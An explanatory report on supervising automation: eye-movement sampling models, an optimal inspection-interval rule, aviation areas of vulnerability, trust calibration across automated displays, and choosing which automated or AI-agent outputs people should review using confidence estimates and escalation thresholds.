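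The factors can be hard to separate. In 1950 Paul Fitts and colleagues recorded where 40 pilots looked during landings, and concluded that pilots look most often at the most important instruments. Neville Moray later suggested that the pilots might have looked at those instruments because their needles moved fastest. Nobody could check this, because Fitts had not recorded what the instruments showed. Salience and expectancy are also hard to separate, since a fast needle both catches the eye and leads people to expect more events. Bao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Supervisors’ Visual Attention Allocation Modeling Using Hybrid Entropy*, add that the results of SEEV models have varied significantly because researchers choose and calculate the factors differently.

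### How closely eye movements fit the models

Eisma and colleagues (2018) repeated Senders's six-dial experiment with 86 students and a modern eye tracker. The students watched seven 90-second videos and pressed the spacebar whenever a pointer crossed a line. Their rates of looking correlated at 0.99 with those Senders had reported, and rose with bandwidth almost as gradually as his. Eisma, Hancock and de Winter (2020) conclude in *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior* that his findings have held up over time.

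The replication nevertheless counted against the idea that people look at regular intervals. Students were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the line as when it was 45 degrees away. They also looked more at fast-moving pointers. Both findings fit conditional sampling better than Senders's original rule.

Effort also affected how often students looked at each dial. When the fastest dials were in the middle of the screen, students looked at the fastest dial about 4.3 times as often as at the slowest. When the fastest dials were in the corners, the ratio fell to 1.7, and students detected slightly fewer crossings (48% compared with 53%).

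Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, tested whether people use peripheral vision to tell which pointers are moving fast before looking at them. In half of the trials, the 33 students could see only what was inside a circle that was slightly larger than one dial and moved with their gaze. In these trials, the slope relating looks to bandwidth fell from 0.47 to 0.095, and the share of crossings they detected fell from 46.8% to 31.1%. Much of what had seemed to be learned expectation was apparently a response to visible movement.

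This matters for supervisors whose displays are on different screens, or whose automation can fail without anything moving. They have to rely on expectancy, which did little to guide the students without peripheral vision. However, the students did start to favour the faster dials within each one-minute trial, and Senders gave his participants at least ten hours of training. Operators with years of experience may know much better what to expect than students do after a minute.

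Every crossing counted the same in these dial experiments, so value did not vary. Bao and colleagues varied it by asking 14 students to watch the speeds of four subway fans and giving them more points for responding to the more important fans. The students' eye movements agreed well with a model based on importance and uncertainty. This suggests that people can follow priorities when these are clearly stated and rewarded, which is easier than working them out on the job.

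The models predict average differences between displays much better than they predict when a particular person will look. *Operators' Monitoring Patterns and Fault Recovery in the Supervisory Control* describes an experiment with a simulated pasteurisation plant in which monitoring patterns varied greatly between operators, although everyone used the same interface and automation. Those who handled faults well tended to look at the plant often and did not fixate on a few variables. Looking more widely may have helped them, or more skilled operators may simply be better at both monitoring and handling faults.

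### A simple inspection rule

A supervisor can calculate how often to look at a function from three quantities: the average rate r at which it fails, the cost c per unit of time of an unnoticed failure, and the cost k of each look. The supervisor looks at regular intervals of length T.

Looking costs k every T units of time, or k/T per unit of time. A failure is equally likely to begin at any point between two looks, so on average it lasts T/2 before the supervisor sees it and costs cT/2. Since failures arrive at rate r, they cost rcT/2 per unit of time. The total is:

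cost per unit of time = k/T + rcT/2

Short intervals make the first term large, and long intervals make the second term large. To find the minimum, set the derivative with respect to T to zero:

−k/T² + rc/2 = 0, so T = √(2k/(rc))

Suppose a pump controller fails once in 100 hours, each failure wastes £200 an hour until it is detected, and each look costs 25p of the operator's time. Then rc is 0.01 × 200 = 2, and the best interval between looks is √(0.5/2), or half an hour. At that interval, looking costs 50p an hour and undetected failures cost another 50p, for a total of £1 an hour. Looking twice as often, or half as often, would raise the total to £1.25. A supervisor can therefore do fairly well with rough estimates of r, c and k.

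The square root also means that if a function becomes four times as likely to fail, it needs only twice as many looks. Each extra look helps less than the last, because it shortens a delay that is already short.

Often the supervisor has a fixed number of looks to share out. Suppose an operator has 60 looks an hour for two functions, and an undetected failure of either costs £90 an hour. The weaker function fails once in ten hours and the stronger one once in 90, so their rc values are 9 and 1. If a function gets n looks an hour, its undetected failures cost rc/(2n) per hour. The total is lowest when the looks are in proportion to the square roots of the rc values, which here means 3 to 1:

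| Looks per hour (weaker, stronger) | Cost of weaker function | Cost of stronger function | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 30 | 15.0p | 1.7p | 16.7p |
| 45, 15 | 10.0p | 3.3p | 13.3p |
| 54, 6 | 8.3p | 8.3p | 16.7p |

The weaker function should get more attention, but not in full proportion to its risk. Giving it nine times as many looks is no better than treating both functions alike. Giving it all 60 looks would be worse than either, because a failure of the stronger function could then continue indefinitely.

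Checking a function takes time the supervisor could spend on other work. A simulation from the Cognitive Dynamics Lab suggests that people should check more often when a miss has worse consequences or when checking is quicker. They should also check more often when their main task is slow, because each check then takes less time relative to that task.

The derivation makes four assumptions, which may not always hold: failures are rare enough that two seldom occur between looks, they persist until seen, every look detects any failure present, and failures occur independently of the looks.

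If the operator notices a failure on only half of looks, the average delay is 1.5T instead of 0.5T, and the best interval is shorter by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. This applies only if each look has an independent chance of catching the failure. If the operator doesn't know what the fault looks like, more looks will not help.

The rule changes if a failure disappears after a time D whether or not anyone sees it. As long as looks are at least D apart, each one catches rD failures on average. If catching that many is worth more than k, the supervisor should look every D units of time, which catches every failure. If it is worth less, the supervisor should not look at all. A supervisor without enough time for every function should fully cover the ones where a look is worth most, even if this leaves others unwatched.

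Regular intervals can also be a mistake when those being inspected can predict them. *Optimal Dynamic Monitoring*, by Varas and colleagues, gives the example of a restaurant that cleans up for an announced inspection and pays less attention to hygiene the rest of the time. A supervisor who inspects people may therefore need to vary the timing, though this problem doesn't arise with equipment such as a pump.

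### Does a missed failure prove complacency?

Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki used the idea of optimal sampling to criticise the experiments on complacency. If complacency is sub-optimal monitoring, as Merritt and colleagues define it, researchers have to work out the optimal sampling rate before they can call anyone complacent. Even a person who samples optimally will miss some failures while looking elsewhere.

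In the experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, each fault that the automation missed lasted ten seconds. A supervisor whose other work allowed only one glance every 15 seconds would miss a third of these faults, because any fault that began in the first five seconds after a glance would end before the next one. If the glances came at random, averaging 15 seconds apart, the supervisor would miss about half.

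It is also unclear whether participants should have looked more often. When the automation was 87.5% reliable, it left two faults for the person to catch every ten minutes. Someone who looked every ten seconds would find a fault on only one look in 30. Whether this was worthwhile depends on how much each look harmed the other tasks and how much a fault mattered, and there is no definite best frequency unless both are given a value.

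People can also miss a great deal when they have nothing else to do. In the 2018 dial experiment, students whose only task was to watch the dials missed about half of the crossings, and it would be odd to call them complacent.

The economists Mackowiak and Wiederholt (2011) reach a similar conclusion in *Inattention to Rare Events*. They model people who plan as well as they can with a limited ability to process information. These people are unprepared for improbable situations, especially when the best action is largely unrelated to what works in normal times. Sensible use of attention can therefore leave people poorly prepared for a rare failure, though that may still be a good reason to change the incentives or the system.

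*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tests the argument more directly by calculating the optimal strategy for a simulated flight task and comparing it with data from earlier participants. In the model, the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. This seems to contradict the inspection rule, but it would make sense if faults disappear after a fixed time and are worth catching. The supervisor should then look once in every such period, whether faults are common or rare.

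People monitored constant, highly reliable automation less efficiently than the model recommends, at a higher total cost. Complacency from growing trust should have made their monitoring worse over time, but it improved, which counts against complacency as the explanation.

The original experiments give another reason not to excuse these participants entirely. People with variable automation caught more faults and did no worse at the other tasks, so these participants could apparently have caught more without their other work suffering. Moray and Inagaki are right that a miss does not prove complacency, but comparing groups can still show that one monitored badly.

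An organisation that investigates a single missed failure usually doesn't know whether the operator looked at the function often enough. Before blaming the operator, it should compare how often they looked with how often they should have, given the function's failure rate, the consequences of a failure and the operator's other work.

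## Knowing in advance which functions and situations are weak

An organisation can learn much of what it needs to know about how a function fails before a shift starts, and record it in a map of weak places, a list of the functions and situations that need extra attention. Unlike the lamp at the self-checkout, the map doesn't depend on a signal for each case, so it can cover mistakes like the mispriced pears.

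### Where the map comes from

Failure records are the most direct evidence of where automation is weak, provided that they include the conditions as well as the failures. Suppose a company's delivery robots got stuck on 100 of 10,000 trips, an overall failure rate of 1%. If 1,000 of the trips took place in snow and 80 of the failures happened on those trips, the failure rate was 8% in snow and about 0.22% otherwise. This 36-fold difference is not visible in the overall rate. If a stuck robot costs the same in any weather, the square-root rule from the previous section implies that a remote supervisor should look at each robot about six times as often when it snows.

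Records are less informative about rare failures. A function that fails on average once in 100 uses has about a 5% chance of completing 300 uses without failing (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 300 uses without a failure are weak evidence that its failure rate is much lower than 1%. Records also leave out failures that nobody noticed, and a software update can make old records misleading.

Even a new system has stated operating limits. In automated driving, engineers call them the operational design domain, which might exclude heavy rain or roads without lane markings. However, these limits usually only separate permitted conditions from forbidden ones. A supervisor also needs to know which permitted conditions the automation handles worst.

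Analysis can find weaknesses that have not caused a failure yet. In failure mode and effects analysis, a standard engineering method, engineers ask how each part of a system could fail, what would cause the failure, what effects it would have, and whether anyone would notice in time. The last question is especially important for supervision, because people need to check a function more often if its failures are hard to notice.

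The results depend on what the engineers count as a failure. Skraaning and Jamieson, whose simulator study cast doubt on the lumberjack effect, proposed a taxonomy of automation failures in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They argue that researchers have usually thought of failure as an automated function that stops working. Their taxonomy also covers failures caused by interactions between parts of a larger system, and breakdowns between the automation and its users.

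In the 2009 crash of a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 near Amsterdam, a radio altimeter failed, and the automation unexpectedly changed to a mode that gave less protection than the crew expected, according to Billman, Corry and colleagues (2025) in *Initial Measures Show Web-Delivered Learning Module Improves Pilots' Monitoring & Anticipation*. The crew concentrated on a checklist and some confusing messages instead of on flying the plane. A map of weak functions that listed only "altimeter failure" would have left out most of what the crew needed to know.

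Less serious incidents can also add to the map. Burian (2016), in *Flight Path Monitoring*, a NASA workshop for pilots, used incident reports about the flight management system, the computer that stores the route and guides the autopilot along it. The last column of this table suggests what an operator could learn from four of them:

| What happened | Type of failure | Possible entry on the map |
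|---|---|---|
| The programmed departure route disappeared from the computer shortly after lift-off | A function stopped working | Check that the route is still there after engaging automatic navigation |
| The computer set a wrong course on a departure that the pilot had flown before without trouble | A function kept working but gave a wrong output | Check familiar routes again after a database update |
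| The crew loaded a new database, but the old one stayed active while the status page showed the new one's name | Parts of the system combined badly | Check which database is active, not just which one is loaded |
| The crew left out part of an approach, and the plane flew to a waypoint called AIGLE instead of one called AQILA | People and automation misunderstood each other | Compare the whole list of waypoints with the chart |

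In the third incident, the aircraft had three flight management computers, but none gave a warning because all three had started with the same outdated data. Comparing machines doesn't reveal an error they all share.

Burian asked pilots when they should most suspect that the computer is untrustworthy. Two of these four incidents suggest that one such time is just after a database update. Crews can easily apply this rule because they always know when the last update was. *Cognitive Engineering in Training*, by Billman, Baron and Mumaw (2023), similarly identifies dependence on old or incomplete information as a source of vulnerability.

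### Areas of vulnerability in flight

The Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014) maps in detail which situations are weak. A working group from airlines, aircraft manufacturers, pilots' unions and US government agencies wrote it, mainly for the managers who set airline procedures and training. It covers only monitoring of the flight path, which includes the aircraft's speed and its movements on the ground.

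The working group divided a flight into areas of low, medium and high vulnerability to deviations from the intended path. An area can be vulnerable because a deviation is more likely there or because it would have worse consequences. The group also considered how much time the crew would have to correct a deviation.

An airline crew normally has a "pilot flying", who controls the aircraft directly or through the autopilot, and a "pilot monitoring", who checks the flight path and handles tasks such as the radio. The guide sets out how both should behave in each area:

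| Area | Where it applies | How often to look at the flight path | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Straight and level cruise above 10,000 feet; stopped with the parking brake on | Normal: as often as when flying straight and level by hand | Either pilot may do paperwork, eat or prepare for later stages, as long as one keeps monitoring |
| Medium | Climbs and descents; other flight below 10,000 feet; taxiing away from runways | Elevated: as often as when approaching a turn or other change by hand | The pilot monitoring may do short, essential tasks, such as changing the programmed route |
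| High | Changes of course, altitude or speed; the last 1,000 feet before levelling off; flight close to the ground; approaching or crossing a runway | High: as often as when carrying out a major change by hand | Both pilots avoid other tasks if possible; the pilot monitoring does anything that cannot wait |

The working group acknowledged that "no objective numeric scale exists" for these rates of looking. Its rule of thumb is that pilots should look often enough to notice a deviation before it becomes serious. The comparison with manual flying gives them a familiar standard. But a pilot who stops paying attention while flying by hand soon finds out because the aircraft drifts, whereas one who stops monitoring an autopilot usually gets no such feedback and may not realise that they are looking too rarely.

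How often a pilot should look at the flight path also depends on the other pilot. If one pilot has to look down to reprogram the computer, they should announce it so that the other can look at the flight path more often.

Pilots can use the areas to rearrange their work as well as their attention. They can brief the approach during cruise, for example, so that they have less to do during the descent. They can also change the situation. A crew that needs time to deal with a new route can ask to enter a holding pattern, and a crew that is taxiing can create a low area at any time by stopping and setting the parking brake.

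The map is less useful when most of a flight falls into one area. On a short flight that never climbs above a few thousand feet, nearly the whole flight may count as highly vulnerable, so the crew can't pay less attention during one part to concentrate on another. The working group suggests that such crews check the destination weather and set out their approach charts before starting the engines, and put the charts away only after taxiing in.

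The areas also show which situations are risky, but not which automated function is most likely to cause trouble in them. A crew that knows only that it is in a high area still has dozens of indicators to choose from. The guide's advice on altitude changes is more specific. At 1,000 feet before levelling off, the pilot flying should call out the remaining distance and the autopilot mode they expect next, such as "altitude hold". Both pilots then know which function to watch and what it should do.

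Errors with a function can also cluster in particular situations. In a Flight Safety Foundation article, Abbott reports that mistakes with the flight management system were more common when workload was high or when air traffic control had changed a clearance. An airline could therefore put "route changes after an amended clearance" on its map, which would be more precise than "descent" or "flight management system" alone.

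### How strong the evidence is

The working group analysed 188 reports of monitoring errors that pilots at one major US airline had submitted. It found that 66% of the errors occurred during climb, descent, approach or landing. Descent alone accounted for 52 errors, and cruise for 16.

These are counts, but a map of weak situations should show errors per hour. If the flights had spent as much time in cruise as in those four phases together, the hourly error rate would have been nearly eight times as high in the four phases. With longer cruises, the difference would be larger. The counts therefore probably understate how concentrated the errors were, unless the flights were very short.

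However, pilots can report only the errors they know about. If a pilot neglects the instruments for five minutes in cruise and nothing happens, the pilot has nothing to report. The same lapse just before levelling off could lead to an altitude deviation and a call from air traffic control, which detected the problem in a third of the incidents. The reports may therefore be a better record of where lapses had consequences than of where they occurred. Knowing where lapses had consequences may also be more useful for deciding where to direct attention.

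The reports also cover failures by people, which may not occur where the automation is weakest. Pilots are busy during a descent, so they could miss more there even if the autopilot were equally reliable throughout the flight. Moving other work out of the descent would leave them more attention for monitoring, but it would not make a badly designed autopilot mode easier to understand.

The guide also uses data from more than 15,000 observations of normal airline flights. Observers rated how well each crew monitored and cross-checked, and recorded the errors that the crew mismanaged. Their ratings for the period before take-off compare as follows:

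| Monitoring rating | Mismanaged errors per flight | Flights with at least one mismanaged error |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 2.1 | 72% |
| Marginal | 1.3 | 57% |
| Good | 0.7 | 38% |
| Outstanding | 0.7 | 39% |

As the working group points out, the link between monitoring and errors is only a correlation. Fatigue or too much work could cause both poor monitoring and more errors. The observers who rated the monitoring also recorded the errors, so a badly handled error may have lowered their opinion of a crew's monitoring. Outstanding crews did no better than good ones, which suggests that any benefit may level off. Even if better monitoring prevents errors, the data would not show that dividing a flight into areas improves monitoring.

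Two other findings in the guide suggest that crews may have difficulty noticing when they move from one area of vulnerability to another. In one incident, a crew was cruising at 33,000 feet when a lavatory began to leak. While the first officer read out the manual and the captain discussed the leak with the flight attendants, they flew past the point where they should have turned left 60 degrees and ended up 15 to 20 nautical miles off course. The guide classes level cruise as low vulnerability and the start of a turn as high, so the crew had entered a high-vulnerability area without realising it.

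Dismukes and Berman observed 60 airline flights and found that the most common monitoring lapse was a late or missing callout. In 137 of 211 such cases, the pilots left out the call due 1,000 feet before levelling off, or made it only after an automatic chime. The guide's high area begins at that same point. If pilots often miss this boundary, an automatic reminder may be more reliable than their memory of the chart.

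*Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020) reports that later international guidance, from 2016, recommended teaching areas of vulnerability and defining a suitable monitoring rate for each. A 2017 circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended training pilots to recognise predictable situations where deviations are more likely. Mumaw and his co-authors consider the guide's concepts useful for teaching pilots to plan their workload.

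Mumaw and colleagues are sceptical about teaching pilots where to move their eyes. They found no evidence of a recognisable scanning pattern for the whole flight deck, although studies have found a few for the basic flight instruments. They think a skilled pilot forms an expectation of what the aircraft should be doing and looks for information that could confirm or contradict it. Looking twice as often during a descent may therefore achieve little if the pilot doesn't know which mode the autopilot should be in.

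A simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens supports this. The researchers made the display show an incorrect autopilot mode during the climb. None of the pilots reported the error, although the researchers had asked them to report anything unusual. A third never looked directly at the incorrect mode, but most looked at it without recognising that it was wrong.

A proper test of the areas would measure whether crews who use them miss fewer deviations than crews who don't. The more recent study by Billman and colleagues tested a broader web tutorial on monitoring and anticipating problems during descent. Thirty-eight airline pilots took a multiple-choice test before the tutorial and another version at least two days afterwards. Their average score rose from 53.9% to 80.0%.

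This suggests that pilots can learn the concepts behind good monitoring. But the study had no control group that took both tests without the tutorial, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The researchers also had not yet tested whether the tutorial would improve pilots' monitoring in a simulator.

### Telling operators where automation is weak

A 2004 experiment by Bagheri and Jamieson, *The Impact of Context-Related Reliability on Automation Failure Detection and Scanning Behaviour*, provides more direct evidence. "Context-related reliability" means that the automation works better in some conditions than in others. Participants used a multi-task flight simulation like the one in the complacency experiments and were told about the context in which the automation was less reliable. With this information, they detected more of its failures, and their other tasks did not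 suffer.

The complacency experiments had found that people monitored automation poorly when its reliability was constant. Bagheri and Jamieson's result suggests that this was partly because they lacked information. Participants who know only that automation sometimes fails have no reason to check it at one moment rather than another. If they know when it is likely to fail, they can do their other work at safer times. The result is less relevant to systems whose weak conditions are unknown or hard for the operator to recognise.

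Simply telling people how reliable the automation is may have less effect. In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use of Automation* (2016), Barg-Walkow and Rogers gave people an aid that was right 75% of the time. They told different participants that its reliability was 60%, 75% or 90%. One experiment lasted two days and another four.

At first, participants expected the aid to be as reliable as they had been told. Those told 90% corrected their estimates after the first day, but those told 60% underestimated the aid throughout both experiments. Still, the three groups differed little in how they used it.

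Comparing the two studies closely is risky because their tasks and measures differed. Information about context could plausibly be more useful, though, because it helps operators decide which outputs to check. Operators who know that a system often fails after a database update can check its outputs then, whereas knowing that it is 90% reliable gives them only a general level of confidence. The second study also suggests that an organisation should be careful not to exaggerate a weakness, since people may continue to believe in it after experience should have corrected them.

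Operators also discover where automation is weak. In one of Burian's incident reports, the crew knew that their aircraft's autopilot was sometimes "sloppy" at levelling off. When it failed to level off at 8,000 feet, the pilot flying took over and stopped the descent at 7,800. Billman, Baron and Mumaw identified skills and knowledge that pilots acquire through experience but not through training, so less experienced pilots may lack them. An organisation can collect this knowledge for its map but should check it against records, because a pilot may remember one alarming failure better than hundreds of uneventful flights.

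### Whether people keep weak and strong functions apart

A map can direct attention only if people treat the functions on it differently. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), Lee and See describe three ways in which trust can match or fail to match what automation can do:

- Calibration is how closely a person's trust corresponds to the automation's actual capability.
- Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If resolution is poor, a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust.
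- Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular part of the automation or a particular time. Functional specificity means trusting one function or mode more than another. Temporal specificity means changing one's trust as the situation changes.

Suppose three displays are 70%, 85% and 95% reliable, and we ask four people how often they expect each one to be right:

| | Weakest display | Middle display | Strongest display |
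|---|---|---|---|
| Actual reliability | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Ann | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Ben | 80% | 83% | 87% |
| Cara | 50% | 65% | 75% |
| Dev | 70% | 85% | 95% |

Ann is almost exactly right about the average, but her trust has no functional specificity, so she trusts the weakest display too much and the strongest too little. Ben distinguishes between the displays, but with poor resolution. Cara underestimates every display by 20 percentage points, so she is poorly calibrated. But her resolution is perfect, so if she can check only one display, she will choose the right one. Dev's trust is accurate in every respect.

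For targeted supervision, Cara's mistake may do less harm than Ann's. Cara might check too much overall, but she would concentrate her checks in the right place. An organisation that asks operators only how much they trust "the system" would miss this difference and probably conclude that Ann's trust was better.

In *System-Wide versus Component-Specific Trust Using Multiple Aids* (2010), Keller and Rice tested whether people trust each automated aid according to its own reliability (component-specific trust) or treat several aids as a single system and trust them all to a similar degree (system-wide trust). Participants in a flight simulation tracked a moving target while monitoring gauges, with automated aids that were either perfect or imperfect. The results fitted system-wide trust better. When a perfect aid appeared alongside an unreliable one, participants treated both in much the same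 way.

An operator who judges one function by how others perform may misdirect attention. After one function fails, the operator may keep checking another that never fails, which leaves less time for the weak one. The operator may also trust a weak function because those around it work well. For example, an excellent autopilot could lead a crew to trust the database that feeds it.

Foroughi and colleagues (2019) studied a larger set of displays in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*. Ninety-six people monitored three automated displays with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%, under low and high workload, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Participants divided their attention fairly equally between the displays throughout, and the share of failures they detected hardly varied with reliability. They detected fewer failures when workload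 was high, and they overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms.

When someone detects the same share of failures on every display, most of the undetected failures are on the weakest one. If all three displays handle the same number of events, the 70% display fails six times as often as the 95% display, so that person will miss six times as many failures on it.

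Foroughi and colleagues concluded that people default to system-wide trust when they monitor several automated displays. The eye movements are consistent with this but don't prove it. People may look equally often at displays that are equally busy, even if they trust them differently. They may also need more experience to learn which display is weakest.

An older experiment suggests that trust does not always spread so widely. Muir and Moray (1996), in another paper called *Trust in Automation*, studied people operating a simulated process plant. When one function of an automatic component proved unreliable, operators also lost trust in another function of the same component, but not in an independent component elsewhere in the plant.

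People may group functions that look alike or seem to belong together, which could reconcile these findings. They may see several similar gauges with similar aids as one system, but not two machines with different jobs. If so, designers might be able to make trust more specific by marking the boundaries between functions more clearly. But a driving study found that separating an automated vehicle's subsystems did not improve the calibration of trust, so people may not adopt a distinction just because the designer makes it.

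Knowing which functions are weak matters more when their failure rates differ more. Under the inspection rule from the previous section, if failures were equally harmful and the displays equally busy, Foroughi and colleagues' participants should have given the three displays about 47%, 33% and 19% of their looks. Dividing their looks equally would have increased the harm from undetected failures by only about 12%. For two functions whose failure rates differ by a factor of 36, as in the snow example, an equal division would cause about 50% more harm than the best division.

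Small differences in reliability may not be worth teaching to operators. For large differences, it is probably safer to write checks of the weaker functions into procedures, so that supervision does not depend on how much an operator trusts each function. For example, a crew that generally trusts its flight management system can still follow a rule to check the route against the chart after every database update.

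## Estimating errors case by case and choosing what a person reviews

Knowing where automation is weak helps an organisation decide which functions to check. But even a weak function is usually right, so a person who reviews everything it produces will spend most of their time on correct outputs. Targeting by case tries to avoid this by estimating how likely each output is to be wrong.

Suppose a benefits office has a system that makes 1,000 decisions a day. Fifty are wrong, and officials have time to review 100. If they pick 100 at random, they will see five errors on average. If they instead review the 100 that a signal ranks as most doubtful, they might see 30. Officials who correct 80% of the errors they see would then correct 24, compared with an average of four under random review.

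### Where the estimates come from

Many automated systems produce a probability along with their answer. A till that identifies fruit by camera might give 55% to one kind of apple and 40% to another, which is a good reason for the attendant to look. Language models can provide both the probabilities they assign to the words they produce and the confidence they state when asked, and the two can differ. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tested a small language model in three simulated environments, including an online shop. Before any special training, the model's word probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence did in all three.

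A model's own probability is easy to obtain and useful for close calls like the apples. It is much less useful when the model gives a wrong answer a high probability. If nobody has trained the till on the new variety of pear, it can only divide its probability among the fruits in its training data, and it may give 97% to the cheaper pear.

An organisation can also run several systems on the same case, or one system several times, and review the cases where the answers differ. This reveals answers that depend on chance or on the quirks of one system, but it would not have exposed the outdated data that the three flight management computers shared. Suppose two systems approve or refuse the same 1,000 claims, and each gets 50 wrong. If their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on only two or three claims, so comparing them exposes nearly every error. If half of each system's errors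 are shared by the other, 25 wrong decisions will go unreviewed because the systems agree.

Agreement between models can be a very poor sign of accuracy when they make the same errors. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three AI models predict whether attempts at programming tasks would succeed. All three made the same prediction for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When told to look for flaws in a finished solution, the models agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of their shared predictions were right.

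A detector of unfamiliar inputs measures how much a new case differs from the training examples, without using the system's answer. It could flag the new pear even though the till is 97% sure, if the pear looks different enough from the fruit in the training images. It would miss a new variety that looks just like an old one, and it would not catch mistakes about familiar fruit. It may also flag harmless novelties, such as an ordinary apple in a new kind of bag.

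Alternatively, developers can train a separate model to predict errors, using past cases with known outcomes. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes one for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a web browser. This simple model combines features of the whole run, including how uncertain the agent was in its early steps and how its confidence changed, into one estimate of the chance of error. Such a predictor can use patterns that the agent's own confidence does not reflect. But it needs many cases with known outcomes, and these are scarce because agent runs are expensive to carry out and to check. It is also unlikely to detect kinds of error that nobody noticed or recorded in those cases.

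A separate model could also check the record of a run for contradictions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. This suggests that a checker would often have evidence to find. However, a language model annotated the runs, so its mistakes could affect the figures. The study also covered only failures, so it doesn't show how often a checker would wrongly flag a successful run.

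### Calibration and discrimination

Like Ann's trust in the three displays, a system's confidence can be accurate on average and still not help anyone choose what to review. Suppose three systems make the same 1,000 decisions at the benefits office, with the same 50 errors, and differ only in the confidence they report:

| System | Confidence in the 100 riskiest decisions | Confidence in the other 900 | Errors found by reviewing the 100 least confident |
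|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 95% | 5 on average |
| B | 70% | 97.8% | 30 |
| C | 99% | 99.9% | 30 |

System A is perfectly calibrated, because it reports 95% confidence on every decision and 95% of its decisions are right. But it has no discrimination, so officials have to pick which decisions to review at random. System B is also calibrated, and it gets 70 of the first 100 decisions right and 880 of the other 900. System C is badly overconfident, since its figures imply only about two errors in 1,000 decisions. But it ranks the decisions in the same order as B, so officials with time for exactly 100 reviews would do equally well with either.

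Researchers usually measure the two properties separately. For calibration, they often group outputs by stated confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. This is the expected calibration error, and zero is perfect. For discrimination, they often use the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. System A scores 0.5, while B and C score about 0.76.

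If past outcomes are available, developers can often fix poor calibration easily by adjusting each figure to match them. If C's "99%" decisions turn out to be right 70% of the time, they can replace 99% with 70%. Poor discrimination is harder to fix. When Kaddour and colleagues rescaled the estimates that one model gave after inspecting finished work, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But this kind of rescaling keeps the cases in the same order, so the AUROC would have stayed at 0.58 and a supervisor would have had no better idea of which work to check.

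### When to escalate a case

A review is worthwhile if it is likely to save more than it costs. Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, r the chance that the reviewer corrects it if it is wrong, L the loss from an uncorrected error, and k the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is pL. With one, it is p(1 − r)L + k. The office should therefore escalate the case when:

p × r × L > k

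Suppose a wrong decision costs £200, a review costs £4, and r is 0.8. Reviewing pays if p is above 4/(0.8 × 200), or 2.5%. The 100 decisions at the top of the ranking have an average p of 30%, so reviewing one saves an expected £48. The other 900 contain 20 errors, but their average p is only 2.2%, so a review saves about £3.56 on average, less than the £4 it costs. Unless the office can tell which of these 900 are more likely to be wrong, it should stop after the first 100.

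This calculation requires calibrated estimates. With System C, p would appear to be 1% even for the riskiest decisions, so the expected saving would seem to be £1.60 and the office would review nothing.

The decisions most likely to be wrong are not always the ones most worth reviewing. A decision with a 1% chance of error and a possible loss of £5,000 justifies a £4 review if the official would correct four in five such errors, because the expected saving is £40. A decision with a 30% chance of error and a possible loss of £200 does not justify the same review if the official could correct only one such error in 20, because the expected saving is £3. Bainbridge's objection applies here too, because it makes little sense to send people decisions that they cannot judge.

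The rule also assumes that reviewers never change a correct decision to a wrong one. If they wrongly change a share s of correct decisions, and the resulting errors cost as much as the others, the expected saving falls to (pr − (1 − p)s)L. When s is 2%, the saving for a decision with p at 5% falls from £8 to £4.20, which barely covers the cost of the review. For a decision with p at 30%, it only falls from £48 to about £45. Reviewers therefore need to be especially careful not to introduce errors when most of the decisions they see are correct.

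The escalation rule is closely related to one that Chow proposed in 1970 for classifiers with a "reject option", which can decline to answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains that the best strategy in Chow's model is to decline whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of rejecting. Dividing both sides of the escalation rule by r gives p × L > k/r, which is Chow's rule with a cost of rejecting that depends on the reviewer. For example, a £4 review by someone who corrects 80% of errors counts as costing £5.

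Chow assumed that the true probabilities were known, but they rarely are. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who showed that Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimated probabilities are far off. They suggested using different thresholds for different classes of answer. The benefits office might do this if its system tends to be overconfident about refusals but not about approvals.

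An organisation that cannot put a price on errors can use a risk–coverage curve instead. Coverage is the share of cases that the system handles without review, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. With System B, selective risk is 5% at full coverage and 2.2% at 90% coverage. With System A, it stays at about 5% however many decisions officials review, because they can only choose which ones to review at random.

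*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes two ways to choose a point on such a curve. An organisation can set a maximum error rate and automate as much as possible within it, or it can set a minimum coverage and make the error rate as low as possible. The benefits office has to set a minimum coverage, because it has time for only 100 reviews and must let the other 90% of decisions through without review. The curve does not include errors that reviewers fail to correct. After the office's review, six errors remain in the 100 reviewed decisions and 20 in the rest, so the overall error rate is 2.6%.

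### Deferring to people and asking for help

Ranking cases by p alone takes no account of the reviewer. Researchers on "learning to defer" try to include them. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an approach in which a model either makes a prediction or passes the case to another decision-maker.

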